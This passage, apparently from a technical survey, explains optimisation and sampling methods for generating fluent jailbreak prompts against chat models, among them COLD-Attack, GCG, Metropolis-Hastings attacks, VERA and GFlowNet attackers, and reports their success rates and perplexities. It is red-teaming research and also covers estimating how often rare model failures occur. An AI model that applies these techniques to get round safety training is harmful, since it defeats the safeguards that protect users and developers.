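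The third setting inserts new text between the request and a fixed closing instruction such as "please answer cheerfully". The probability of everything after the request is a product of two factors:

p(insert | request) · p(closing | request, insert)

A left-to-right readability score, such as AutoDAN's, covers only the first factor. Suppose "Answer as a sailor would," has a log probability of −8 after the Lisbon question, and "Talk like a sailor, and" has −10. The left-to-right score favors the first insert. But the closing phrase has a log probability of −12 after the first insert and −3 after the second, so the second has the better total, −13 compared with −20. When the fluency energy covers the complete prompt, the gradient of the second factor reaches every position in the insert from the first step.

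Qin and colleagues had tested the same ability on stories, where a program had to write a sentence joining a given beginning to a given ending. Readers scored the fit with the ending at 2.68 out of 5 when the model saw only the beginning. COLD, which also used the ending, raised that score to 3.06, which still leaves plenty of room for improvement. The fit with the beginning was about equal, at 3.95 without COLD and 4.00 with it.

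For the insertion attacks, Guo and colleagues used Llama-2 as the target and four kinds of closing instruction, which asked for a certain tone, certain words, a file format or the style of a social network. These are averages over the four:

| Method | Judged success | Response follows the closing instruction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insert | 15% | 16% | not reported |
| GCG | 47% | 32% | 2,384 |
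| AutoDAN (Zhu and colleagues) | 70% | 48% | 141 |
| *COLD-Attack* | 85% | 68% | 61 |

The perplexity gap is expected from the argument. The success gap is less certain, because string matching puts AutoDAN slightly ahead, at 88.5% against 82%. But GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human ones better than string matching did, and AutoDAN's responses often strayed from the request without containing a refusal phrase, so string matching counted them as successes.

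### Results from 2024

The main comparison used the continuation setting, 50 requests from AdvBench and four now-obsolete open models with about seven billion parameters each. Each cell gives the share of requests on which GPT-4 judged the attack successful, followed by the perplexity of the prompts.

| Target model | Plain request | GCG | GCG with a perplexity penalty | AutoDAN | *COLD-Attack* |
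|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 30% | 92% / 822 | 70% / 78 | 84% / 33 | 86% / 33 |
| Guanaco | 26% | 84% / 407 | 68% / 51 | 80% / 50 | 84% / 31 |
| Mistral | 4% | 42% / 814 | 32% / 123 | 84% / 80 | 90% / 26 |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 68% / 5,740 | 28% / 1,142 | 68% / 152 | 66% / 25 |

The row for Llama-2, which had the most safety training, is the most informative. Each request counts for two percentage points, so the success rates of GCG, AutoDAN and *COLD-Attack* are nearly the same, but their perplexities differ by a factor of more than 200. On all 520 AdvBench requests, *COLD-Attack* reached 67% on Llama-2 at a perplexity of 27, so the small sample did not overstate its success rate. These runs left out the system prompt, and including it makes Llama-2 harder to attack. Giving fluency more weight also lowers the success rate.

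The comparison with GCG is uneven because *COLD-Attack* generated eight prompts per request and AutoDAN also had eight attempts, while GCG had one. For COLD-Attack, GPT-4 picked the response that violated ethics most clearly, then judged it using a second prompt. GCG's success rate would probably have been higher with eight attempts. Eight independent attempts would raise a 30% success rate to 94%, but attempts on the same request are far from independent, so the actual advantage was smaller.

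*COLD-Attack* is fast enough to make eight tries per request practical. On one Nvidia V100 graphics card, it took 15 to 28 minutes per request, while GCG took 157 to 235 and AutoDAN took even longer. A different method also called AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm and starts from handwritten prompts, was about as fast as *COLD-Attack*, at 20 to 27 minutes. In these experiments, GCG evaluated up to 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds, or up to 256,000 in all. *COLD-Attack* computed one gradient for each of eight drafts in each of 2,000 steps, or 16,000 gradients in all.

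*COLD-Attack* produced more varied wording than AutoDAN on all four models. Its score for distinct phrases ranged from 0.79 to 0.96, compared with 0.43 to 0.58 for AutoDAN and 0.12 to 0.79 for the genetic version. Self-BLEU, which is lower when prompts resemble each other less, was 0.29 to 0.48 for *COLD-Attack* and 1.00 for AutoDAN on all four models. However, both measures count words, and fifty differently worded prompts may still exploit a single weakness.

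In the paraphrase setting, GPT-4 judged 74% of *COLD-Attack*'s attacks on Llama-2 successful and 78% to 90% on the other three models. Prompts reworded by three ordinary paraphrasing tools, one of them GPT-4, succeeded 2% to 4% of the time on Llama-2 and at most 36% on any model. Those tools did not optimize for attack success, so the comparison only shows that rewording by itself is not enough. *COLD-Attack*'s paraphrases were nearly as close in meaning to the originals as GPT-4's, with BERTScores of 0.71 to 0.74 against 0.75. Requiring words with a positive tone reduced success on Llama-2 from 74% to 58%, and requiring words with a negative tone reduced it to 40%. On Mistral, the positive words reduced success by 30 percentage points, while the negative words did not reduce it.

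### The discretisation gap

All these methods optimise something that the target model will never receive from a user. Suppose one word of a prompt is still open, and its two candidates, "harbour" and "breeze", have embeddings at 0 and 1 on a line. At a point u on that line, let the attack loss be

L(u) = 1 + 50 · (u − 0.4)²

A blend of 60% "harbour" and 40% "breeze" lies at 0.4 and has a loss of 1, so the target model outputs "Ahoy there" with a probability of 37%. "Harbour" alone has a loss of 9, and "breeze" alone has a loss of 19. Replacing the blend with "harbour", the likelier word, therefore reduces the probability to about 0.01%. The discretisation gap is 8, and further gradient steps won't close it because the blend is already at the minimum.

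MuCoLa's projection keeps the search on real words, but without noise, the search may stay on one word or alternate between two. From "harbour", a step size of 0.01 moves u to 0.4, and the projection returns it to 0. A step size of 0.02 moves u to 0.8, which the projection maps to "breeze", and the next step leads back to "harbour".

With Gumbel noise and a low temperature, each draw is close to one real word or the other, so the average loss over many draws is near 0.6 · 9 + 0.4 · 19 = 13. The blend no longer looks like a good answer, and the search shifts probability to "harbour". Soft tokens still only approximate real ones, so GBDA draws several texts at the end and tests each on the target model.

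*COLD-Attack* also uses a very low temperature when it feeds the soft prompt to the target model, which makes the vectors almost one-hot. Guo and colleagues found that a higher temperature would lower the soft prompt's loss further but open a large gap between that loss and the loss of the actual tokens. The drawback of a low temperature is that the gradient gives less information about how to change a token as its vector gets closer to one-hot. For two tokens with probabilities π and 1 − π, the slope of the softmax is π(1 − π)/T, which shrinks towards zero as either probability approaches 1.

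COLD's fluency energy adds to the difficulty because it is a cross-entropy, which is lowest when the logits' distribution matches the language model's. If the language model gives "friend" 37%, "teacher" 33% and "sailor" 30%, the energy is lower for logits that give those same probabilities than for logits that put nearly all the probability on one word. Restricting the final choice to likely tokens restores fluency, but may exclude the word that kept the attack loss low.

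This helps explain why GCG drives the attack loss much lower than *COLD-Attack*. GCG evaluates every candidate as real tokens and minimizes only the attack loss. Guo and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using a GCG-like step to choose the final words.

### How far these methods really sample

Langevin dynamics samples correctly from a continuous distribution if the steps are small and numerous enough. Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) show in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* that COLD and MuCoLa don't sample from the distribution over texts that they were designed for. COLD explores a continuous space in which most points correspond to no text, and the probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its energy. MuCoLa uses gradients only at real tokens, and these gradients don't determine the tokens' energies. For example, two words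 could have energies of 0 and 5, or of 0 and 0, with the same gradient at each word in both cases. MuCoLa would behave identically, although the first word should be about 150 times as likely as the second in one case and equally likely in the other.

Du and colleagues tested COLD and MuCoLa on a toy language with two possible tokens, small enough to calculate the correct distribution exactly. COLD's samples ended far from that distribution, while MuCoLa's came close for some step sizes but never matched it. Samplers that they corrected with an accept-or-reject test generally produced more fluent text and met the requirements better.

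An incorrect distribution matters less to someone looking for one adversarial prompt that works than to someone estimating how common different failures are, because the frequencies in a biased sample are unreliable. The noise still helps produce varied text. Kumar and colleagues found that different starting points hardly affected the diversity of MuCoLa's texts, so most of that diversity came from the noise.

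A 2025 successor, *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues), suggests that the noise contributes much less to quality. Its method, SEA, uses Langevin dynamics to make a model's responses safer. It starts from the logits of an ordinary response and follows the gradient of a reward model, while a second term keeps the text likely under the original model. To limit the discretisation gap, SEA computes the scores on real tokens and uses the soft version only for the gradient.

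On AdvBench requests, SEA reduced a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model's share of harmful responses from 66.0% to 5.6%. Picking the best of 64 ordinary responses reduced it only to 43.9%. Switching off the noise raised SEA's figure only slightly, to 6.7%. Running one chain instead of four raised it to 13.7%, and removing the reward model while keeping four chains raised it to 19.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the gradient and the extra starting points.

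Yuan and colleagues cite *COLD-Attack* as related work, but SEA's task is easier. The unmodified model already responded safely to about a third of the requests, so the search starts close to many acceptable responses. In prompt search, where good solutions are rare, newer methods have relied less on Langevin dynamics. DiffusionAttacker uses a trained diffusion model to produce fluent text, and Turbal and colleagues returned to testing real tokens one change at a time.

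## Metropolis-Hastings and Gibbs sampling: editing a prompt one token at a time

A search that works only with real text has no discretisation gap. It can start from a complete draft, change one word, score the result exactly and decide whether to keep the change. Unlike the left-to-right methods, it can revise any position. Any model or rule that accepts a finished text can provide the scores, without gradients or a shared vocabulary.

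GCG also edits real tokens, but it always moves to the best candidate it has tested. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) chooses partly at random, following rules that ensure a long enough run visits each text in proportion to its probability under a chosen distribution. The usual rule for text is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, whose accept-or-reject test Du and colleagues also used to correct Langevin samplers.

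### The acceptance rule

Let π(x) be the distribution to sample from, and let g(x′ | x) be the probability of proposing text x′ when the current text is x. The sampler accepts the proposal with probability

A = min( 1, [π(x′) · g(x | x′)] / [π(x) · g(x′ | x)] )

If Metropolis-Hastings rejects a proposal, it counts the current text once more as a sample and makes a new proposal. The acceptance decision uses π only through the ratio of π(x′) to π(x), so the normalizing sum over all texts, which is impossible to compute, cancels.

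Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly labels a film review positive, and a tester wants a fluent variant that it labels negative. The tester sets π(x) proportional to the probability of the sentence times the probability of the wrong label. A proposed change of one word lowers the sentence's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ but raises the probability of "negative" from 0.1 to 0.4. If the proposal is symmetric, meaning that the reverse change is equally likely to come up, the ratio is

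(5 × 10⁻⁷ · 0.4) / (10⁻⁶ · 0.1) = 2

and the sampler accepts. From the new review, the reverse change has a ratio of 1/2, so the sampler accepts it half the time. In the long run it spends twice as long on the new review as on the old one, which is what π requires.

Proposals are rarely symmetric. If the language model behind π also proposes the words, it will propose the old word twice as often as the new one, because it gives the old sentence twice the probability. The correction term g(x | x′) / g(x′ | x) is then 2, and the ratio rises to 4, which is the classifier's 0.4 / 0.1. The sentence probabilities cancel because the proposals already reflect them, so acceptance depends only on the classifier.

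Gibbs sampling computes π for every token in the vocabulary at the chosen position, with the rest of the text fixed, and draws the new token from the resulting distribution. Because this is π's exact conditional distribution, the acceptance probability is always 1. But if π includes a chat model's response, a single Gibbs step over a 32,000-token vocabulary takes 32,000 evaluations of that model. Practical methods therefore consider fewer tokens, or use a proposal that takes less computation and correct it with the acceptance test.

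### CGMH: replacing, inserting and deleting words

*CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) applied Metropolis-Hastings to controllable generation. Its π is the probability of a sentence under a language model multiplied by a score for each constraint. The score for a required keyword is 1 if the sentence contains it and 0 otherwise, while the score for a softer constraint, such as closeness in meaning to another sentence, varies gradually.

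At each step, the sampler picks a word and, with equal probability, replaces it, deletes it or inserts another. A forward and a backward language model shortlist words that fit the context, and the sampler applies the Gibbs rule to the shortlist. In one run, six edits turned "what movie do you like most" into "which movie do you think is the best".

When generating paraphrases, the sampler accepted every replacement, as the Gibbs rule implies, but only 8% to 11% of insertions. It accepted 3% to 5% of deletions, because removing one word from a good sentence usually breaks it.

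Volunteers rated the fluency of CGMH's sentences 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 when four keywords had to be included, compared with 0.55 for an earlier constrained beam search. For this test, Miao and colleagues ran the chain for 100 steps and kept the sentence with the lowest perplexity rather than the last one, so they were already using the sampler to search for one good text.

### Mix and Match: proposals from a masked language model

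Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, replaced the shortlist with BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. Their π is exp(−E), where E is a weighted sum of energies. One energy comes from BERT and measures fluency, another comes from an attribute classifier, and others can penalise distance from an original sentence. One step goes as follows:

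1. Mask the word at a random position.
2. Draw a replacement from BERT's probabilities b for that position.
3. Compute the total energy of the new text x′.
4. Accept it with probability min(1, exp(E(x) − E(x′)) · b(old word) / b(new word)).

Accepting every word that BERT suggests is not valid Gibbs sampling, because BERT's predictions for different positions need not come from any single distribution over sentences. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis--Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021), which introduced this Metropolis-Hastings sampler, shows the problem with a two-word example. According to one set of predictions, the first word matches the second 99% of the time, but according to the other, the second word is independent of the first. No joint distribution can satisfy both. The acceptance test avoids the problem because it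 needs only a way to make proposals and a consistent score for whole texts.

That score takes a lot of computation. BERT's fluency energy requires masking each position in turn, so scoring a 20-word text once takes 20 passes. Mireshghallah and colleagues swept over each text 8 to 15 times, which would take 3,200 to 6,000 passes for a text of that length. Their unoptimised program needed 8 seconds per text, compared with 16 for PPLM and 0.4 for FUDGE. Adding a chat model's attack loss as another energy would require only one evaluation per proposal, or 160 to 300 for a 20-word text.

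Human judges preferred the fluency of *Mix and Match* to that of PPLM in 71% of comparisons at 12 tokens and 63% at 20, but only 47% at 50. The sentiment scores are more relevant to adversarial search. The classifier used in the energy function assigned the intended sentiment to 94% to 96% of *Mix and Match*'s texts, while a separate classifier did so for only 65% to 69%. PPLM's texts showed a smaller gap, with 72% to 75% on the first classifier and 58% to 61% on the second. The *Mix and Match* sampler was probably finding some texts that scored well on the first classifier without being clearly positive or negative, which would make them unintended adversarial examples.

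### The Metropolis-Hastings Attack

Asking for them takes only a change of target distribution. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, used

π(x) ∝ p(x) · C(wrong label | x)

where C is the probability that the classifier under attack gives the label. The debt to CGMH is direct. Three of the four authors had worked on CGMH, and the attack uses the same three kinds of edit, a similar shortlist from forward and backward language models, and the same limit of 200 proposals. The main addition is a second version with access to the classifier's gradient, which helps choose the shortlist. This version only replaces words, because insertions and deletions have no usable gradient.

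Zhang and colleagues attacked two classifiers that are very small by current standards. One judged the sentiment of IMDB film reviews. The other read pairs of sentences from the SNLI dataset and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers used 1,000 reviews and 500 sentence pairs that the classifiers had labelled correctly, and compared their attack with a genetic algorithm that replaces words with close neighbours in an embedding space.

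| Data | Attack | Success | Classifier calls | Perplexity | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Genetic | 98.7% | 1,428 | 421 | not applicable |
| IMDB | Metropolis-Hastings | 98.7% | 1,372 | 386 | 17.9% |
| IMDB | With gradients | 99.9% | 748 | 375 | 34.4% |
| SNLI | Genetic | 76.8% | 972 | 834 | not applicable |
| SNLI | Metropolis-Hastings | 86.6% | 682 | 359 | 9.7% |
| SNLI | With gradients | 88.6% | 525 | 332 | 13.3% |

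The clearest gain is on SNLI, where perplexity fell by more than half and success rose by about ten percentage points. Human judgements of fluency were much closer. Volunteers ranked the three versions of 20 SNLI examples from 1 (most fluent) to 3, giving average ranks of 1.80 for the attack without gradients, 1.93 for the genetic algorithm and 2.03 for the attack with gradients. The attack with gradients had the lowest perplexity but ranked last, although 20 examples are too few to rely much on this order.

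On IMDB, volunteers found that at least 96.7% of the examples from each method kept their original sentiment, partly because Zhang and colleagues had forbidden any change to sentiment words and negations. They set no such restriction for SNLI. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the attack changed the second to place the device near his car. The first sentence no longer implies the second, so the classifier's new answer, "neutral", is arguably correct. Some of the SNLI successes are therefore probably not classifier mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack needs a limit on changes in meaning.

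Training on the attack's output offered little protection. After Zhang and colleagues added examples from the gradient-free version to the IMDB training data, that version still succeeded 95.7% of the time and the gradient version 99.7%.

Later methods tried to make fewer edits. The Reversible Jump Attack (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2024) samples the number of words to change, along with which words to change and their replacements. A second Metropolis-Hastings stage then tries to restore original words without losing the effect on the classifier.

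### Leaving out the correction

Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021), in *R&R*, kept the random acceptance but deliberately broke the algorithm. Their method masks a span of words and draws replacements from BERT, with extra weight for words that preserve the original meaning. A "critique score" C combines penalties for high perplexity, for low similarity to the original and for failing to change the classifier's label. The acceptance probability is

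min( 1, exp(C(x′) − C(x)) )

with no correction for how often each text comes up as a proposal. Every few steps, a rollback restores any original words that are not needed for the misclassification.

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues report that leaving out the correction biases the sampler towards sentences with higher critique scores and makes the attack more effective. They give no figures for this comparison, but the film review example shows how such a bias can arise. The ratio was 4 with the correction, because the language model's probabilities had already shaped the proposals. Without the correction, the ratio is 2, and those probabilities count twice, once in the proposal and once in the acceptance test. After many steps, the sampler visits texts in proportion to p(x)² · C(wrong label | x) instead of p(x) · C(wrong label | x).

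In *R&R*, this double counting favours words that are both fluent and close in meaning to the original. That would help in these tests, because an example counted as a success only if its similarity to the original exceeded 0.95. It might well hurt against a carefully trained chat model, where effective prompts are much harder to find than fluent ones.

Across five datasets, the method's success rate against BERT classifiers was on average 16.2 percentage points higher than that of CLARE, which also uses a masked language model but picks whichever single-word change misleads the classifier most. Both took about 15 seconds per example. Random acceptance also beat a greedy rule that kept only improvements, because the greedy version got stuck at texts that no single edit could improve.

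### Greedy Coordinate Diffusion

Turbal and colleagues apply proposals of this kind to chat models, but drop the acceptance test altogether. The proposals come from a diffusion language model, which has learned to fill in text with any number of words missing. BERT needs a nearly complete sentence to make good suggestions, whereas this model can start from a prompt that consists entirely of masks. One round goes like this:

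1. Choose some positions at random and mask each in turn. The diffusion model lists the likeliest tokens for that position, given the text on both sides.
2. Build a batch of candidates, each with one token from these lists.
3. Fill any remaining masks in a single step, so that the target model receives a complete prompt.
4. Compute the loss of every candidate. It combines the attack loss with a penalty for high perplexity and, if the searcher wishes, the loss of a filter model.
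5. Keep the new token from the best candidate, discard the words that filled the other masks, and start again.

In the Lisbon example, the prompt might be the weather question followed by "Answer like a [mask] [mask]". The diffusion model proposes "friend", "teacher" and "sailor" for the first gap. It then completes each version, perhaps as "sailor today", and the search uses the target model to find which completed prompt makes "Ahoy there" most likely. The search keeps "sailor" but leaves the last gap open. This only roughly solves the problem of unfinished text, because it uses one plausible ending instead of summing over all of them. When Turbal and colleagues deleted the remaining masks instead of filling them, the target model produced the exact target response in 42% of runs, down from 100%.

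The proposal resembles a Gibbs step because it uses the context on both sides and changes one position. But a Gibbs step would sample a candidate with probability proportional to π, while this algorithm always takes the best one. Its final prompts are therefore not samples from p(x | y) or any other stated distribution.

Greedy selection was essential to the results. With random selection from the same proposals, no run produced the target response, and the lowest loss reached averaged 2.28, compared with 0.07 for greedy selection. Fluent proposals were therefore not enough by themselves. The comparison doesn't test Metropolis-Hastings, which would also have used the loss. It is also consistent with *R&R*'s finding that random acceptance beats greedy acceptance, because the two greedy rules differ. The rule in *R&R* rejects every change that makes the prompt worse, whereas Greedy Coordinate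 Diffusion takes the best candidate in the batch even if the current prompt was better, so it can escape a local minimum.

As in *Adversarial Decoding*, the models exchange text, so they can have different vocabularies. Of the methods compared on four open chat models, this one had the highest judged success rates. The choice of diffusion model may matter a good deal, but Turbal and colleagues tried only one.

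### Slow mixing

Metropolis-Hastings guarantees the right distribution only in the long run, and for text this can take a very large number of steps, a problem called slow mixing. Take again a prompt that can name either New York or Los Angeles, and suppose π is 10⁻⁶ for either city but 10⁻¹² for "New Angeles" or "Los York". To get from one city to the other by changing one word at a time, the sampler has to go through one of these mixed names. With symmetric proposals, it accepts that step about once in a million attempts.

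*Language Generation via Combinatorial Constraint Satisfaction* (2020) describes the same problem in CGMH. One-word edits reach only a few neighbouring sentences, and when all of them score badly, the chain stays stuck at a sentence that breaks the constraints. The paper addresses this by building a tree search into the proposal.

Another remedy is to mask several words at once, which Goyal and colleagues found gave faster generation and better samples. *R&R* worked best with three-word spans, among tested lengths of one to four. But BERT fills the masks independently, so, like GBDA's table, it often proposes mixtures of the two cities, which the acceptance test must then reject. Coherent proposals become even rarer as the spans get longer.

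A good starting text helps more than anything else. Miao and colleagues began their paraphrases from the original sentence, and replacing a tenth of its words at random made little difference. When they replaced all the words, the results were still unsatisfactory after 100 sweeps. An attack on a review classifier can start from the original review, which is fluent and often only a few words away from being misclassified. A plain request to a chat model is also fluent, but it may be many edits away from a prompt that works.

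Every proposal, even a rejected one, also requires a run of the target model. At an acceptance rate of 10%, each accepted edit takes ten runs on average. The runs for one chain must happen in sequence, because each proposal depends on whether the last one was accepted, whereas GCG scores hundreds of candidates in a single batch. Running many chains at once, as *R&R* does, can keep the hardware busy and gives more attempts and more variety, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps a chain needs to get from a bad start to a good prompt.

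### When correct samples are mostly failures

Even a perfect sampler may return prompts that don't work. Suppose that one fluent prompt in a billion, weighted by p(x), makes the target model say "Ahoy there" with probability 0.5, and that all the others do so with probability 10⁻⁶. Under p(x) · p_target(y | x), the effective prompts have a total weight of 10⁻⁹ · 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the rest about 10⁻⁶. An exact sample from p(x | y) is then an effective prompt only about once in 2,000 draws. The formula is correct, since it describes which prompts probably came before an observed "Ahoy there", and most of those would be ordinary prompts that produced it by chance.

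Someone looking for effective prompts can square the factor for the target response. The totals become 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹², and more than 99% of exact samples would now work. This is why the weight on the attack loss matters so much. It is also why attackers lose little by abandoning correct sampling, since they didn't want the distribution given by Bayes' rule. But the reweighting does not speed up the search. The effective prompts are still one in a billion, and the sampler must still reach them through a series of acceptable edits.

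### Estimating how often rare behaviour occurs

A developer may want to know how likely a model is to misbehave, and for that purpose the frequencies have to be right. If a behaviour occurs once in a billion inputs, ordinary sampling will almost certainly miss it in testing, but a widely used model may show it every day. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q that favours the behaviour and then corrects for the favouritism:

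Pr(behaviour) = average over samples from q of [ p(x)/q(x) if the behaviour occurs, otherwise 0 ]

Suppose q makes every prompt that leads to "Ahoy" 100,000 times as likely as it is under p, and 10% of the samples from q lead to "Ahoy". Each of those samples gets a weight of 1/100,000, so the estimated probability of "Ahoy" under p is one in a million. If a faulty sampler visits such prompts twice as often as it should under q, the estimate doubles.

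*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were sequences of independently drawn tokens, such as random English words, and the behaviour was the model giving one particular token the highest logit. Wu and Hilton chose tokens for which the probability of this was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as measured on about four billion random inputs, and allowed each method only 65,536 model calls. Ordinary sampling would usually find no examples with that many calls.

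One of their methods runs Metropolis-Hastings on

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(target token's logit / T)

where the temperature T sets how strongly q favours the behaviour. The proposals are an adaptation of GCG. The sampler picks a random position, computes the gradient there and draws a replacement at random, favouring tokens that should raise the logit. An attack algorithm thus became a proposal for a sampler, and the acceptance test restored the correct distribution.

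Importance sampling gave better estimates than methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits and extrapolate into its tail, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them, partly because many of the raw estimates were zero. The main weakness of importance sampling is that the sampler has to find examples of the behaviour to estimate its probability, so the task is at least as hard as adversarial search. An estimate of zero may mean that the behaviour is extremely rare or that the sampler got stuck.

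In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and sample the model's responses. They studied how often an eight-million-parameter model trained on children's stories writes text that scores as very hard to read on a standard readability formula. The sampler cuts the current story at some point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. Because the model makes the proposal, its probabilities cancel, as the language model's did in the film review, and the decision depends on the change in readability.

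They ran chains biased to different degrees toward unusual readability scores and combined the results. They discarded the first tenth of every chain because it still reflected the starting point, and they also discarded any set of chains that differed too much from one another. With about 400 million generated tokens for each approach, the combined estimate measured probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. The hardest text to read was highly repetitive, with one syllable repeated dozens of times, and the model gave some of it a surprisingly high probability.

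Slow mixing affected this work too. A few texts with both extreme scores and high probability made the sampler reject nearly everything else, so Dorman and colleagues capped the readability score. Doubling the chain length still changed some tail estimates substantially, though probably not their order of magnitude. The method also needs a score that changes gradually, as readability does. If a behaviour is either present or absent, nearly every text has the same score and the score can't guide the sampler, so a developer must first find a smoother measure that correlates with the behaviour.

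## Learned samplers: drawing prompts that fit a given response

Most of the searches described so far start from scratch for each new question. A Markov chain that has found a good prompt for the Lisbon question, for example, reuses nothing from that search when the question is about Porto. Some researchers consider this wasteful and would rather train a model on what effective prompts look like, then draw each new prompt with as little computation as any other text. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because it spreads the computation of one training run over many later draws. AdvPrompter, the trained suffix writer of Paulus and colleagues, was a step in this direction. Later methods try to learn the whole distribution of prompts that fit a given response.

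### The posterior over prompts

The formula for control already gives this distribution up to a constant. With the constant written out, it is

p(x | y) = p(x) · p_target(y | x) / Σ over all prompts x′ of p(x′) · p_target(y | x′)

The prior p(x) is the probability of a prompt x before we know the response y, and the posterior p(x | y) is its probability once we do. In a simple example, only three prompts exist and the response is "Ahoy there".

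| Prompt | Prior | Likelihood of the response | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Lisbon question alone | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 7.7% |
| The question, then "Greet me warmly" | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 | 15.4% |
| The question, then "Answer like a sailor" | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 | 76.9% |

The products add up to 0.0117, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The rarest prompt receives about 77% of the posterior because it is 90 times rarer than the plain question but 900 times as likely to produce the response.

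The three methods below approximate the posterior, or something close to it, without computing the denominator.

### VERA: training an attacker model

Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERA*, fine-tune a language model, the attacker, until its own distribution q(x) is close to the posterior. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The unknown denominator enters only as a constant, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising

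average over x drawn from q of [ log p_target(y | x) + log p(x) − log q(x) ]

The first term rewards success, and the second rewards plausibility. The third rewards variety, since −log q(x) shrinks as the attacker puts more probability on a single prompt. In the three-prompt example, an attacker that copies the prior scores −6.57, and one that always writes the sailor prompt scores −4.71. An attacker that matches the posterior scores −4.45, which is the maximum.

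Commercial services don't reveal p_target(y | x), and many different responses may count as a success. *VERA* therefore replaces this probability with a judge model's score, from 0 to 1, for the target's response. The attacker writes a batch of prompts, the target responds, and the judge scores the responses. REINFORCE, a standard method for learning from sampled outcomes, then makes the attacker more likely to write the prompts that scored higher.

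*VERA* was tested on eight target models, all now obsolete, using the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench test set. It had the highest success rate of all methods compared on six of them, including 70.0% on Vicuna-7B, 53.3% on GPT-3.5 and 48.5% on Gemini Pro. It did much worse on the two Llama-2 models, with 10.8% and 21.0%, while GCG, which uses gradients, reached 32.5% and 30.0%.

Training accounts for roughly half of this success. In a separate test, the trained attacker succeeded on 94.0% of requests, while the same model without training succeeded on 48.5% with the same written instructions and number of attempts.

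Lochab and colleagues also compared *VERA* with two methods that start from handwritten prompts, GPTFuzzer and the genetic AutoDAN. *VERA*'s prompts shared fewer phrases with one another than those from the other two methods. Given 1,250 seconds per request, *VERA* found more than five times as many successful prompts as GPTFuzzer and 2.5 times as many as AutoDAN, though it sent more queries to the target.

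The method falls short of the argument for it in two ways. It needs a new training run for every request, so it saves work only for someone who wants many prompts for the same request. Training also stops at the first success, because the attacker degenerated when training continued, so q(x) may still be far from the posterior. *VERA-V* keeps the three-term objective.

### GFlowNets: probability in proportion to reward

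A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, train an attacker this way with the reward

R(x) = (toxicity of the target's response)^(1/β) · p(x)^(1/γ)

A classifier supplies the toxicity score, averaged over several responses, and β and γ set the balance between toxicity and fluency. For each prompt, training reduces the loss

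( log [ Z · q(x) / R(x) ] )²

where Z is a single number that the model learns along the way. The loss is zero for every prompt only if q(x) = R(x)/Z, which makes Z the sum of all the rewards. If the rewards are the products in the table, Z should end at 0.0117. An attacker that writes the sailor prompt half the time then has a loss of (log 0.65)², or 0.19, on that prompt, and training pushes its share up towards 77%.

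When the weights match, *VERA*'s objective has the same ideal solution as the GFlowNet loss, but *VERA* learns only from prompts the attacker is currently generating. The GFlowNet loss is valid for any prompt, including stored ones, so training can reuse a rare success many times.

The first stage worked poorly on safety-trained targets, probably because so few prompts earned any reward. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage, which they call smoothing. They keep every first-stage prompt that passes thresholds for toxicity and fluency, then fine-tune the original language model to imitate those prompts. Fine-tuning gives each prompt equal weight, so the final attacker no longer samples in proportion to reward.

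The targets were GPT-2, Dolly-v2-7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker had no particular request to fulfil, so any response that the classifier labelled toxic counted as a success. On Gemma-2B, 11.6% of prompts succeeded after the first stage and 85.2% after the second. Plain REINFORCE reached 98.5%, but its prompts were nearly identical. A reinforcement-learning method with a bonus for novelty found no successful prompts.

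Variety also helped when Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to refuse the prompts each method had found. Training on the two-stage attacker's prompts protected the model against the other reinforcement-learning attackers, but training on their prompts did not protect it against the two-stage attacker.

### Inpainting: filling in the prompt

An ordinary language model predicts responses from prompts and can't easily do the reverse. *VERA* and the GFlowNet work around this by training an attacker. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, by Lüdke and colleagues, needs no training for the attack, because a masked diffusion language model can fill in a missing prompt as readily as a missing response:

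1. Write down the desired response and put masks where the prompt should be.
2. Let the model predict all the masked words at once. Keep the most confident predictions.
3. Repeat until no masks remain, holding the response fixed throughout.

Given "Ahoy there! Lisbon will be sunny tomorrow", the model might fill in "What's the weather in Lisbon tomorrow? Answer like a sailor." This method doesn't use the target model until the prompt is complete, whereas DiffusionAttacker and the Greedy Coordinate Diffusion of Turbal and colleagues both use it while generating the prompt.

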